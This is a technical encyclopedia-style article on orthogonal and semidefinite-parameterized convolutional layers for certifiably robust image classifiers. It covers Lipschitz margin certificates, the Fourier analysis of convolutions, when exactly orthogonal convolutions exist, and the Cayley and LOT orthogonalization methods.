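# Orthogonal and semidefinite-parameterized convolutional layers

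## Lipschitz constants, certificates and convolutions as matrices

Orthogonal and semidefinite-parameterized convolutional layers are used to build image classifiers whose outputs provably change no more than their inputs do. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image and takes a weighted sum of the pixels beneath it at every position. Vision networks stack many such layers, and ordinary training puts no useful limit on how much the stack amplifies a small change in the image. Orthogonal and semidefinite-parameterized layers guarantee a limit whatever values training gives their weights. The semidefinite kind are named after the matrix inequalities that guarantee it.

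The limit matters because of adversarial examples, which are images with a perturbation, often too small to see, that changes the predicted class. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras et al., 2026) compares the main defenses. Adversarial training, which trains the network on perturbed images, makes attacks harder but gives no guarantee against untried attacks. Exact verification of a trained network is NP-complete for common architectures, so it does not scale. Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the image. Its guarantee is only probabilistic, and it often needs thousands of passes through the network for a single image (Prach, 2025, *Robust Image Classification with 1-Lipschitz Networks*), while a network with a known limit on its amplification needs one.

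### The Lipschitz constant and the margin certificate

A function f is L-Lipschitz if

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all inputs x and x′,

where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. The smallest L that works is the Lipschitz constant of f, the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two inputs. A 1-Lipschitz function never stretches any distance. For a linear layer, which multiplies its input by a matrix W and perhaps adds a fixed bias, the Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm of W. That is its largest singular value, the singular values being the factors by which W stretches a certain set of perpendicular directions.

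If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two together stretch them by at most L₁L₂. A stack of 1-Lipschitz layers is therefore 1-Lipschitz, however deep it is. When a network adds the outputs of two branches, their Lipschitz constants add.

Applying the same rule to a network after ordinary training gives a valid but usually loose bound. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) estimated that for a network trained without regularization, their layer-by-layer bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. This looseness explains the preference for fixing the constant before training.

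The certificate takes a few lines to derive. Suppose a 1-Lipschitz network gives the correct class the highest score, ahead of the runner-up by a margin M. Now perturb the image by some vector of length ε. Let a be the change in the score of the correct class and b the change in the score of any one rival. The whole vector of scores moves by at most ε, so a² + b² ≤ ε². The lead over that rival shrinks by at most |a| + |b|, and since (|a| + |b|)² ≤ 2(a² + b²), it shrinks by at most √2 · ε. The prediction therefore cannot change while

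ε < M / √2.

An output change of Euclidean norm ε reduces the margin M the most, by √2 · ε, when it lowers the correct score by ε/√2 and raises the rival's by the same amount. A network with Lipschitz constant L therefore has a certified radius of M / (√2 · L).

A common test radius for CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 color images in ten classes, is 36/255, or about 0.141 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. Certifying an image at that radius requires a margin above √2 × 0.141, or about 0.2. An image with a margin of 0.25, for example, has a certified radius of about 0.177, which is enough. A perturbation of length 0.141, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each by less than one of the 256 brightness levels.

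Certified robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a margin above √2 · ε. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, because a correct prediction without a certificate may still be robust. The measure counts only correct predictions because a certificate establishes only stability, and an incorrect prediction with a large enough margin also receives one.

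A large margin does not by itself imply robustness, because the certified radius also depends on the Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues plot how two classifiers behave around one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, which by the formula above corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34.

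### A convolution as one large matrix

All of this requires knowing the spectral norm of a convolution, and preferably all its singular values. The ideal case is an orthogonal matrix, a square matrix Q with QᵀQ = I, which preserves the length of every vector and has all singular values equal to 1. A layer with different input and output sizes can at best be semi-orthogonal, meaning that UᵀU = I or UUᵀ = I. Trockman and Kolter (2021), in *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform*, note that a matrix with at least as many outputs as inputs can preserve every length, while one with fewer outputs has to send some directions to zero and can only guarantee that no vector gets longer.

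Take a layer with m input channels and m output channels on an n×n image, where a channel is one layer of values, such as the red component. The output at channel c and position (r, s) is

Y(c, r, s) = Σ K(p, q, c, d) · X(d, r+p, s+q),

where the sum runs over input channels d and kernel offsets (p, q). This is linear in X. Flatten the image into one long vector and the whole layer becomes multiplication by a single matrix with mn² rows and mn² columns, mostly zeros, with the same few kernel weights repeated along its diagonals. For 64 channels on a 32×32 image that matrix has about 4.3 billion entries, although a 3×3 kernel holds only 36,864 weights. Nobody wants to compute singular values that way.

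Circular padding, which treats the image as if its edges wrapped around, gives a way out. Feed the layer a pure wave: let input channel d hold the values a(d) · ω^(ur+vs), where ω = e^(2πi/n) and the pair (u, v) is the frequency. Substituting this into the formula gives

Y(c, r, s) = ω^(ur+vs) · Σ P(c, d) · a(d), with P(c, d) = Σ K(p, q, c, d) · ω^(up+vq).

The output is the same wave with different amplitudes in the channels, and the small m×m matrix P for that frequency describes the change completely. This requires wrapping, which restarts the position at zero past the edge. The wave has the right value there because ωⁿ = 1.

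Every n × n image is a sum of n² waves, one per frequency and all perpendicular to one another. The Fourier transform finds their amplitudes and, when suitably scaled, preserves length. In the Fourier basis, the convolution's matrix is block diagonal, with one channel-by-channel block per frequency. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018), in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*, proved that the singular values of the convolution are exactly those of all the blocks taken together.

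- The spectral norm of the convolution is the largest spectral norm among its frequency blocks, so the layer is 1-Lipschitz exactly when every block has norm at most 1.
- The convolution is orthogonal exactly when every block is unitary, which is the complex-number version of orthogonal.

In the example with 64 channels, 1,024 matrices of size 64×64 replace the single matrix with 4.3 billion entries. Sedghi and colleagues report that their method takes on the order of n²m²(m + log n) operations, compared with n⁶m³ for the direct method, and they implement it in two lines of Python. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) removed the logarithmic factor of the Fourier step for a fixed number of channels.

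Most practical networks pad with zeros instead of wrapping. The matrix is then Toeplitz, with constant diagonals but no wrap-around, and no longer splits cleanly into frequencies. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) starts from the circular case as an approximation and adjusts it. An upper bound needs no approximation, because zero padding is equivalent to placing the image in a larger frame of zeros, convolving circularly there and cropping the result. Neither adding zeros nor cropping increases the norm, so a norm bound that holds on the larger frame also holds for the zero-padded layer, although exact orthogonality does not carry over so easily.

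### Why the reshaped kernel is not enough

Several early methods flatten the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and one column per weight in that channel's filter, then constrain this matrix instead of the much larger matrix of the full convolution. This does not bound the layer's Lipschitz constant by 1.

The smallest counterexample has one channel and one dimension. The kernel [1/√2, 1/√2] replaces each value in a signal with the sum of that value and its neighbor, divided by √2. Written as a one-row matrix, the kernel has length 1, so its single row is orthonormal and its spectral norm is 1. But with wrap-around, the layer turns a constant signal of ones into a constant signal of 2/√2 = √2, stretching it by 41%. Ten such layers in a row stretch it by a factor of 32, and a certificate that assumed a Lipschitz constant of 1 would overstate the safe radius by the same factor.

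Here each frequency block is a single number, the factor by which the kernel multiplies a wave at that frequency. At frequency u, its magnitude is √2 · |cos(πu/n)|. This is √2 for the constant signal, which the layer therefore amplifies too much, and falls to 0 for a signal that alternates between +1 and −1, which the layer erases.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) proved in *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* that an orthogonal reshaped kernel is necessary but not sufficient for an orthogonal convolution in general. A convolution first copies the image into overlapping patches and then multiplies each patch by the reshaped kernel. They attribute the gap to the copying, a linear map that the reshaped matrix leaves out. Its singular values are very uneven because pixels appear in several patches. The two conditions are equivalent when the kernel moves by its own width each time, so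 that patches do not overlap.

Tsuzuku and colleagues showed that a convolution's true norm lies between the norm of the reshaped matrix and √N times that norm, where N is the largest number of patches that share a pixel. If the reshaped matrix has norm 1, dividing the weights by √N therefore guarantees that the layer's norm is at most 1. For a 3×3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time, N is 9, so the divisor is 3, which is often larger than necessary. For example, the width-two kernel [1, 0] copies its input and already has a true norm of 1, but this rule divides it by √2, so the layer shrinks every signal to 71% of its norm.

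### Gradient norm preservation

Shrinking keeps certificates valid but makes them smaller, and it makes the network harder to train. Training adjusts weights by sending a gradient backwards from the output. At each layer, the chain rule multiplies the gradient by Jᵀ, where J is the layer's Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. In a 1-Lipschitz layer, J has norm at most 1, so the gradient's length can stay the same or shrink but cannot grow. If each layer keeps 90% of the length, 40 layers keep 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. This is only an illustration, because real layers do not shrink every gradient by the same factor.

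In *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks*, Li, Haque and colleagues (2019) call a layer gradient norm preserving if its Jacobian J satisfies ‖Jᵀg‖ = ‖g‖ for every g. For a square linear layer, this is equivalent to orthogonality. A layer that meets this definition cannot have more outputs than inputs. A semi-orthogonal layer preserves gradient norms if it reduces dimension and distances if it increases dimension.

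Attenuation also weakens the certificate directly. If the true slope of the network is 1.5% of what its bound allows, the margin grows very slowly as an image moves away from the decision boundary, yet the formula still divides by the full bound. Multiplying all the scores by 67 does not help, because that multiplies the Lipschitz bound by 67 too. For two classes, the best possible certificate is the distance to the decision boundary, and Brau and colleagues observe that the gradient of this distance with respect to the image has length 1 almost everywhere. A 1-Lipschitz network can match this distance only if no layer shrinks the gradient.

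The activations between linear layers also affect the length of the gradient. These are simple nonlinear functions, without which a stack of linear layers would be equivalent to a single linear map. The standard activation, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. It is 1-Lipschitz, but its derivative is zero wherever its input is negative, so it can shrink the gradient. For example, if a gradient of (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, reaches two ReLU units and the second has a negative input, the gradient becomes (0.6, 0), which has length 0.6.

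*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves a limit on networks with a single output, weight matrices of norm at most 1, and a 1-Lipschitz, non-decreasing activation applied to each number separately. If such a network has a gradient of norm 1 almost everywhere, it is linear. These networks therefore cannot represent even |x|, which has slope 1 or -1 everywhere except at 0. The paper's remedy is an activation that sorts its inputs. The common version, MaxMin, takes channels in pairs and outputs the larger value followed by the smaller. Its Jacobian either leaves a pair unchanged or swaps it, so a gradient of (0.6, 0.8) comes out as (0.6, 0.8) or (0.8, 0.6), with the same length.

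The absolute value function shows how MaxMin and ReLU differ under a Lipschitz bound of 1. One linear map sends x to the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), and after the activation a second linear map combines the two entries with weights of size 1/√2, so both maps have norm 1. MaxMin turns the pair into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the weighted difference of its entries is exactly |x|. ReLU leaves one entry at |x|/√2 and sets the other to zero, so the weighted sum is |x|/2, which has only half the permitted slope.

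The effect also appears in trained networks. Li and colleagues used 1-Lipschitz networks to estimate the Wasserstein distance between two sets of images. Each network gives a lower bound on the distance, so a higher estimate is better. With the same orthogonal convolutions, MaxMin reached 9.91 and ReLU 8.28. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a systematic review, still presents sorting activations such as MaxMin as the solution to ReLU's loss of gradient.

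However, 1-Lipschitz residual networks, whose layers add a correction to their input, can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function even with ReLU, according to a 2025 theorem by Murari and colleagues that Brau and colleagues cite. MaxMin also has a theoretical weakness. Prach proposed a different activation to address it, but this barely improved robust classification in practice.

A second theorem by Anil and colleagues states that if a single-output network with norm-constrained weights has slope 1 almost everywhere, every weight matrix can be replaced by one whose singular values all equal 1 without changing the function. This is the best argument for exact orthogonality. Constraining only the largest singular value lets the others shrink. Li and colleagues observed this in a layer rescaled by its spectral norm, where many singular values fell to zero during training.

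This leads to two families of layers. Exactly orthogonal convolutions fix every singular value at 1, using methods such as the Cayley transform, the matrix exponential or products of small orthogonal blocks. Norm-bounded layers need only never increase the distance between two inputs. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (Boissin et al., 2025) describes the second family as a way to avoid the computation needed for full orthogonalization while still limiting the loss of gradient. Some norm-bounded layers limit this loss with a residual connection, which carries the input past the weights, and others with a rescaling that leaves weights unchanged if they are already orthogonal.

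## When an exactly orthogonal convolution exists

No choice of weights makes some convolutional layers orthogonal. Whether orthogonal weights exist depends on the numbers of input and output channels, the kernel size, the stride (the number of pixels the kernel moves between outputs) and the padding.

### Counting rows and columns

A convolutional layer with a k×k kernel and stride s maps c input channels of size sn×sn to m output channels of size n×n. Its matrix K has one row per output value and one column per input value, so it has mn² rows and cs²n² columns. Because n² is a factor of both, whether K has more rows than columns, fewer, or the same number depends only on how m compares with cs².

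- If m ≥ cs², the matrix is tall or square and its columns can be orthonormal, so that KᵀK = I. Then ‖Kx‖² = xᵀKᵀKx = ‖x‖², and the layer preserves the norm of every input.
- If m ≤ cs², the matrix is wide or square and its rows can be orthonormal, so that KKᵀ = I. Its transpose then preserves every norm, so gradients keep their length.

Comparing only the channel counts can give the wrong answer. For example, a typical downsampling layer takes 64 channels of 32×32 pixels to 128 channels of 16×16. The number of channels doubles, but the number of values halves, from 65,536 to 32,768. Here cs² is 256 and m is 128, so the matrix is wide and only its transpose can preserve every norm.

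The names used in the literature are also an unreliable guide to whether the rows or the columns are orthonormal. Achour, Malgouyres and Mamalet (2022), in *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, call both kinds orthogonal and distinguish a row case from a column case. Su, Byeon and Huang (2021), in *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework*, define an orthogonal layer as one that preserves the norm of every input, which a wide matrix cannot do. The main text of *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* calls the wide case column orthogonal, although the proof in its appendix correctly uses orthonormal rows. It is best to work out the orientation from the matrix shape.

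The orientation also matters when layers follow one another. The product of two matrices with orthonormal rows has orthonormal rows, and the same holds for columns, but the product of one of each need not have either. For example, a layer with orthonormal columns can turn a number x into the pair (x, 0), and a layer with orthonormal rows can then keep only the second entry, so the output is always 0. The composition is still 1-Lipschitz, so a certificate remains valid, but the gradient through it is zero.

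### The existence condition under circular padding

Achour and colleagues proved exactly when an orthogonal convolution exists under circular padding, for inputs at least as wide as the kernel:

- in the wide case, m ≤ cs², one exists if and only if m ≤ ck²;
- in the tall case, m ≥ cs², one exists if and only if s ≤ k.

The two cases combine into a single test: an orthogonal convolution exists exactly when s ≤ k or m ≤ ck².

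The impossibility half of the proof bounds the rank of K by counting the input values that the kernel covers. At each of the n² output positions, the kernel covers k² pixels in each of the c input channels. The layer therefore uses at most ck²n² input values, and the columns of K for the remaining inputs are zero, so K has rank at most ck²n². K needs rank mn² to have orthonormal rows, which requires m ≤ ck², and rank cs²n² to have orthonormal columns, which requires s ≤ k.

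For the other half, we only need to construct one orthogonal kernel. We divide the input into s×s cells, one per output position, and let each output channel copy one pixel of the cell from one input channel, using a different combination of pixel and input channel each time. No two output values copy the same input value, so the rows of K are distinct standard basis vectors and therefore orthonormal. The kernel can reach min(k, s)² pixels of each cell, so there are enough combinations in the wide case whenever m ≤ ck². In the tall case with s ≤ k, the first cs² output channels copy every input value once and the rest output zero.

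These kernels only move pixels around. They prove that orthogonal kernels exist, but not that any of them are useful.

| Layer | m and cs² | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 kernel, 3 → 64 channels, stride 1 | 64 > 3, tall | s ≤ k: 1 ≤ 3 | exists and preserves every input norm |
| 3×3 kernel, 64 → 128 channels, stride 2 | 128 < 256, wide | m ≤ ck²: 128 ≤ 576 | exists and preserves every gradient norm |
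| 1×1 kernel, 64 → 128 channels, stride 2 | 128 < 256, wide | m ≤ ck²: 128 > 64 | impossible |

The impossible layer is common in residual networks (ResNets), which use it as a shortcut around blocks that halve the resolution and double the channels. A 1×1 kernel with stride 2 skips three of every four pixels, which leaves 64n² usable input values, too few for 128n² orthonormal rows. A 2×2 kernel with the same stride covers every pixel and avoids this shortage.

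A convolution can be orthogonal even when its stride s is larger than its kernel size k. With 64 channels in and 64 out, a 1×1 kernel with stride 2 can keep one pixel in four, and its rows are orthonormal. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme* states that no orthogonal kernel exists when s > k, but this is true only in the tall case.

Few common layers fail the test. Achour and colleagues checked all 49,152 combinations of 1 to 64 input channels, 1 to 64 output channels, kernel sizes 1, 3, 5 and 7, and strides 1, 2 and 4. An orthogonal convolution exists for 44,924 of them. The other 4,228 all have a stride larger than the kernel. *Orthogonium*, an open-source library of 1-Lipschitz layers (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025), includes tests to check that it rejects the impossible configurations.

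Dilation spaces the kernel's entries apart so that they cover a wider area. Su and colleagues showed that it does not affect whether a kernel is orthogonal, provided that the circular padding is widened to match.

### What the borders rule out

Circular padding gives every pixel the same number of neighbors. Other kinds of padding treat border pixels differently, which is a severe problem for exact orthogonality. The results below are for stride 1.

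"Valid" padding computes an output only where the whole kernel fits inside the image. Achour and colleagues proved that such a layer can never have orthonormal columns if the image is at least 2k − 1 pixels wide. (A 1×1 kernel, which has no border effects, is the trivial exception.) Take a one-dimensional kernel with entries a₀, a₁ and a₂ for each output channel. The first pixel of an input channel meets only a₀, the last pixel meets only a₂, and a pixel in the middle meets all three. If every column is to have length 1, then, summing over the output channels,

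Σ a₀² = 1, Σ a₂² = 1 and Σ (a₀² + a₁² + a₂²) = 1.

The first two equations already make the third sum at least 2, so no kernel satisfies all three.

A convolution with "valid" padding can still have a matrix with orthonormal rows. Every output uses the complete kernel, so the rows of this matrix are a subset of the rows of the circular convolution's matrix. If the circular matrix has orthonormal rows, so does the "valid" one. The convolution then preserves the norms of gradients, but not the norms of all inputs.

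Zero "same" padding, the usual choice in vision networks, surrounds the image with enough zeros to keep the output the same size as the input. It is even more restrictive. If the rows are orthonormal, each must have length 1. At the left border, a₀ falls on the padding, so the row contains only a₁ and a₂. At the right border, the row contains only a₀ and a₁, and in the middle it contains all three. Subtracting the border equations from the middle one gives Σ a₀² = 0 and Σ a₂² = 0, where the sums now run over input channels, so only the central entry a₁ can be nonzero. The same argument applies to columns and to larger kernels, so every orthogonal layer of this type is a 1×1 convolution, which can mix the channels at each pixel but cannot combine neighboring pixels.

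The kernel [0, 0, 1] shifts a signal by one position. Circular padding moves the value that leaves one end to the other end, but zero padding discards that value and its contribution to the norm, so the convolution is not orthogonal.

Exponential layers can still be orthogonal with zero padding, because they sum repeated zero-padded convolutions and the total is not a zero-padded convolution with a single kernel. The result also does not exclude approximately orthogonal kernels, which a training penalty can produce.

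In practice, the choice of padding seems to make little difference to accuracy. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) compared circular and zero padding in a 1-Lipschitz network that moves channels sideways instead of convolving them. With a learned signal marking each pixel's position, circular padding reached 73.2% certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, against 72.6% for zero padding. Without that signal, zero padding was slightly ahead, at 72.4% against 72.1%. The paper's explanation is that zeros at the border give the network some information about position and circular padding does not.

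### One channel leaves only shifts

Many efficient networks use grouped convolutions, which split the channels into g groups that do not mix. The layer is orthogonal exactly when each group's convolution is orthogonal. Grouping divides both m and c by g, so it does not affect the existence test, but it reduces the choice of kernels.

The extreme case is the depthwise convolution, in which each channel has its own kernel and is not mixed with the others. Hu and colleagues prove in Theorem 1 that, with stride 1 and circular padding, a one-channel convolution preserves every norm if and only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1.

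One direction is immediate, since such a kernel only shifts the image and perhaps flips its sign. For the other, take a one-dimensional kernel h with k entries and a signal of length at least 2k − 1. The entries of KᵀK are inner products between shifted copies of the kernel, so KᵀK = I means that

Σ h(i) · h(i + t) = 1 for t = 0, and 0 for every other shift t,

where positions wrap around the signal. Suppose the kernel has more than one nonzero entry, the first at position a and the last at position b. For the shift t = b − a, the sum contains h(a) · h(b). It contains no other nonzero product, because all other pairs of nonzero entries are closer together and the signal is too long for a pair to match by wrapping. The sum is therefore h(a) · h(b), which is not zero, and this contradicts the condition. So there is only one nonzero entry, and the condition for t = 0 makes its square 1.

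The same proof works in two dimensions if the kernel's entries are read row by row, left to right, because no other pair of nonzero entries has the same displacement as the first and last.

The minimum length is necessary, although Hu and colleagues do not state it. On a signal of length 3, the kernel [2/3, 2/3, −1/3] has three nonzero entries and still preserves the norm of every signal. Its squares add up to 1, and the products for a shift of one position cancel: 4/9 − 2/9 − 2/9 = 0. Hu and colleagues' published proof uses only the sum of the entries and the sum of their squares. Both are 1 for this kernel, so the proof has a gap. On long signals, the same kernel stretches some waves by about 22%. For 3×3 kernels, the theorem needs images at least 5 pixels wide, which excludes only layers late in a network, where images are very small.

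An exactly orthogonal depthwise layer with small kernels cannot blur an image or detect an edge. A 3×3 kernel has nine positions and two signs, or 18 possible settings per channel. The kernel cannot change gradually from one setting to another while the layer stays orthogonal, so gradient descent has nothing to adjust. LipNeXt therefore fixes the shifts in advance and learns only how to mix the channels.

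There are several ways to keep some freedom:

- Each channel can have more than one output. The kernels [1/2, 1/2] and [1/2, −1/2] together preserve every norm, because their squared magnitudes at each frequency are a cos² and a sin² of the same angle, which add up to 1.
- The layer can have a stride. Any 2×2 kernel whose four squares add up to 1 gives orthonormal rows at stride 2, because its patches do not overlap.
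- The kernel can cover the whole image. Boissin and colleagues list depthwise convolution as a main use of their exponential layer, and the theorem does not forbid this, because the exact exponential of a small kernel generally spreads over the whole image.

One can also bound the norm without requiring orthogonality, which takes little compute for depthwise layers. *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* (2021) proves that with zero padding and stride 1, the norm is at most the largest magnitude among the Fourier coefficients of the padded kernels. Dividing the kernels by this number makes the layer 1-Lipschitz. For larger strides, the paper gives a smaller estimate that assumes all outputs contribute evenly to the norm. This estimate cannot be used for a certificate, because an input can concentrate its effect on the outputs that the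 stride keeps. The stride-1 bound remains valid for larger strides, since dropping outputs never increases the norm.

### Replacing stride with extra channels

Most methods for building orthogonal convolutions produce only layers with stride 1, so networks usually reduce resolution with invertible downsampling. This operation moves the s² pixels in each s×s cell of a channel into s² separate channels at a single position, which turns c channels of sn×sn pixels into cs² channels of n×n pixels. It only rearranges numbers, so it preserves every norm exactly. An orthogonal convolution with stride 1 then maps the cs² channels to the desired m.

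The factor s² is unavoidable. The rearranged image has s² times fewer positions, so each position must hold s² times as many values to preserve them all. With stride 2, for example, 64 channels of 32×32 pixels become 256 channels of 16×16 pixels.

Su and colleagues showed that every strided convolution is equivalent to an unstrided one on such groups of pixels, and that the first is orthogonal exactly when the second is. For example, a 3×3 kernel with stride 2 becomes a 2×2 kernel on the groups. For each pair of input and output channels, that kernel has 16 weights, seven of which are fixed at zero. The rearrangement also makes an orthogonal ResNet shortcut possible, because a 1×1 kernel applied after it covers a full 2×2 cell of the original image.

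Invertible downsampling makes the convolution larger and slower to orthogonalize. A 3×3 convolution from 64 to 128 channels has 73,728 weights, but after invertible downsampling with stride 2 it has 256 input channels and 294,912 weights. The time needed to make the weights orthogonal grows even faster, because the usual algorithms take time proportional to the cube of the number of channels. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme* gives the slowdown as a factor of s⁶ for stride s, which is 64 for stride 2. Its own layer, AOC, avoids the extra channels by building the stride into the kernel.

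## Orthogonalizing a convolution frequency by frequency

With circular padding, a convolution on an n×n image splits into n² small matrices, one per frequency, and it is orthogonal exactly when all of them are unitary. Linear algebra has several formulas for turning an arbitrary matrix into an orthogonal one, and applying one of them at every frequency makes an arbitrary convolution orthogonal. Trockman and Kolter built a layer this way using the Cayley transform, and later layers use the same procedure with other formulas. Brau and colleagues point out that any such formula designed for dense layers, which connect every input to every output, can be used.

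### The shared procedure

Take a layer with m input channels, m output channels and a trainable k×k kernel.

1. Pad the kernel with zeros until it is as large as the image.
2. Take the Fourier transform of the kernel and of the image. Each frequency now has an m×m complex matrix P from the kernel and a vector of m numbers from the image.
3. Replace each P with a unitary matrix Q computed from it.
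4. Multiply each vector by the Q of its frequency.
5. Transform the result back into an image.

The Fourier transform, the multiplication by Q and the inverse transform all preserve the norm, so the whole layer does too. During training, the gradient passes back through all five steps to the k×k kernel, whose weights can take any values.

The frequency-domain matrices are complex, but the output is real. Because the kernel is real, the matrices at frequencies (u, v) and (−u, −v) are complex conjugates. The formulas below all give conjugate results for conjugate inputs, so the unitary matrices also come in conjugate pairs, and the imaginary parts cancel in the inverse transform. The pairing also means only about half the matrices need orthogonalizing.

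Trockman and Kolter prove the same result differently. They show that the Cayley transform commutes with a unitary change of basis, such as the Fourier transform. Orthogonalizing the small blocks is therefore equivalent to orthogonalizing the large real matrix of the full convolution, and the Cayley transform of a real matrix is real.

The trainable kernel is small, but the finished layer's kernel is usually as large as the image, because the formulas involve inverses and the inverse of a short convolution is usually long. For example, suppose a convolution subtracts from each value half of its neighbor's value. To undo this, we add half of the neighbor's value, a quarter of the next value, an eighth of the one after that, and so on around the whole ring. The weights shrink with distance but never reach zero. Brau and colleagues note that applying such a kernel directly would take far too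 much computation, so these layers multiply in the frequency domain even after training.

Since step 1 pads the kernel to the size of the image, a larger trainable kernel adds no computation to the later steps. Trockman and Kolter found that 5×5 kernels improved accuracy, while 7×7 and 9×9 kernels did slightly worse.

The Fourier transform also makes the layer wrap around at the edges of the image. Trockman and Kolter accept this because they expect little harm when the subject is near the center. In *LOT*, Xu, Li and Li (2022) add a frame of zeros k pixels wide before the transform and crop it off afterwards. The orthogonalized kernel covers the whole padded image, so some of its weights still connect opposite edges. Xu, Li and Li write that the wrap-around brings in only zeros after padding, which would be true of a small kernel but is not true of this one.

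Cropping has a drawback as well. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, point out that the layer moves some information into the frame, so cropping slightly lowers the norm, though the certificate remains valid. Their ImageNet network keeps the frame, which preserves more information but makes the image grow from layer to layer. A larger stride later in the network compensates.

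### The Cayley transform

The Cayley transform starts from a skew-symmetric matrix A, which satisfies Aᵀ = −A. Any square matrix B provides one, since B − Bᵀ is skew-symmetric. The transform is

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

We first show that I + A is invertible. Suppose (I + A)x = 0. Then Ax = −x, so xᵀAx = −‖x‖². Since xᵀAx is a scalar, it equals its transpose xᵀAᵀx, which is −xᵀAx because Aᵀ = −A. So xᵀAx is zero, and therefore x is zero. The same argument shows that I − A is invertible.

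To check orthogonality, note that transposing reverses the sign of A, so Qᵀ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A). Therefore

QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹ (I + A)(I − A) (I + A)⁻¹.

The two middle factors commute because their product is I − A² in either order. Swapping them puts each next to its inverse, so QᵀQ = I.

At a frequency with a complex matrix P, the layer uses A = P − P*, where P* is the conjugate transpose of P. The number x*Ax is then purely imaginary instead of zero. It still cannot equal −‖x‖² unless x = 0, so the earlier proof still holds.

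The simplest interesting case is

A = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]].

Here I − A = [[1, −1], [1, 1]], and (I + A)⁻¹ is exactly half of that matrix. Multiplying the two gives

Q = ½ · [[1, −1], [1, 1]]² = [[0, −1], [1, 0]],

which sends (x, y) to (−y, x), a rotation by 90 degrees. If we replace the 1 and −1 in A with a and −a, the angle becomes 2·arctan(a). Small weights give a layer close to the identity, while a = 10 gives a rotation of about 169 degrees. The size of the weights therefore matters, and Trockman and Kolter found that learning was easier when they trained the overall scale of the kernel as a separate number.

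A signal of four values on a ring, with one channel, is small enough to follow through the whole procedure. Let the trainable kernel have a single nonzero entry, 1/2 at offset 1. Subtracting its transpose adds an entry of −1/2 at offset −1. At the four frequencies, A takes the values 0, i, 0 and −i, and (1 − A)/(1 + A) takes the values 1, −i, 1 and i. All of these have magnitude 1. Transforming back gives the kernel

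[1/2, −1/2, 1/2, 1/2],

which is real and covers the entire ring. Its squares add up to 1, and its products with every shifted copy of itself add up to 0, so the convolution is orthogonal. Because the final kernel is not short, the Cayley layer escapes the rule that leaves one-channel layers only shifts.

**Unequal channel counts.** The formula needs a square matrix. If there are c input channels and a larger number m of output channels, Trockman and Kolter add columns of zeros to make each matrix m×m, apply the transform and keep the first c columns, which are orthonormal. They also derive a shortcut. Let U be the top c×c part of the original matrix, let V be the rest, and let M = U − U* + V*V. The result is then

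(I − M)(I + M)⁻¹ stacked on top of −2V(I + M)⁻¹,

which requires the inverse of only one c×c matrix. For one input and two outputs in the real case, U − U* vanishes and the result is the column

((1 − v²)/(1 + v²), −2v/(1 + v²)).

With v = 1/2 this is (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1. If the layer has fewer outputs than inputs, it transforms the transposed matrix and transposes the result back.

A Cayley matrix never has −1 as an eigenvalue. Suppose Qx = −x, and let x = (I + A)y. Then (I − A)y = −(I + A)y, so 2y = 0 and x is zero, which is not an eigenvector. Every orthogonal matrix without this eigenvalue is the Cayley transform of exactly one skew-symmetric matrix. In two dimensions, the transform produces every rotation except the one by 180 degrees, which it only approaches as the off-diagonal entry a of A goes to infinity. It produces no reflections, because every reflection has −1 as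 an eigenvalue.

Multiplying Q by a diagonal matrix with entries of 1 and −1 can produce any orthogonal matrix, including the missing ones, if the signs are chosen correctly. However, gradient descent cannot search through a discrete set of signs. Trockman and Kolter tried fixing the signs at random before training and saw no improvement.

For convolutions, choosing one sign per channel cannot always remove the eigenvalue −1. On a ring of even length, a one-pixel shift of a single channel reverses the sign of a signal that alternates between +1 and −1, so the shift has the eigenvalue −1. Reversing the channel's sign changes that eigenvalue to +1 but gives a constant signal the eigenvalue −1 instead.

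### LOT and the inverse square root

LOT, short for layer-wise orthogonal training, computes

W = V(VᵀV)^(−1/2)

from an unconstrained matrix V. The inverse square root of a symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues has the same eigenvectors, with each eigenvalue λ replaced by 1/√λ. Orthogonality follows in one line:

WᵀW = (VᵀV)^(−1/2) · VᵀV · (VᵀV)^(−1/2) = I.

The formula sets every singular value of V to 1 and keeps its singular vectors, which gives the orthogonal matrix closest to V. Xu and colleagues write it as (VVᵀ)^(−1/2)V, which is the same matrix when V is square and invertible. When the channel counts differ, the form that uses the smaller of VᵀV and VVᵀ gives a semi-orthogonal matrix. The other form doesn't work because the larger product is not invertible.

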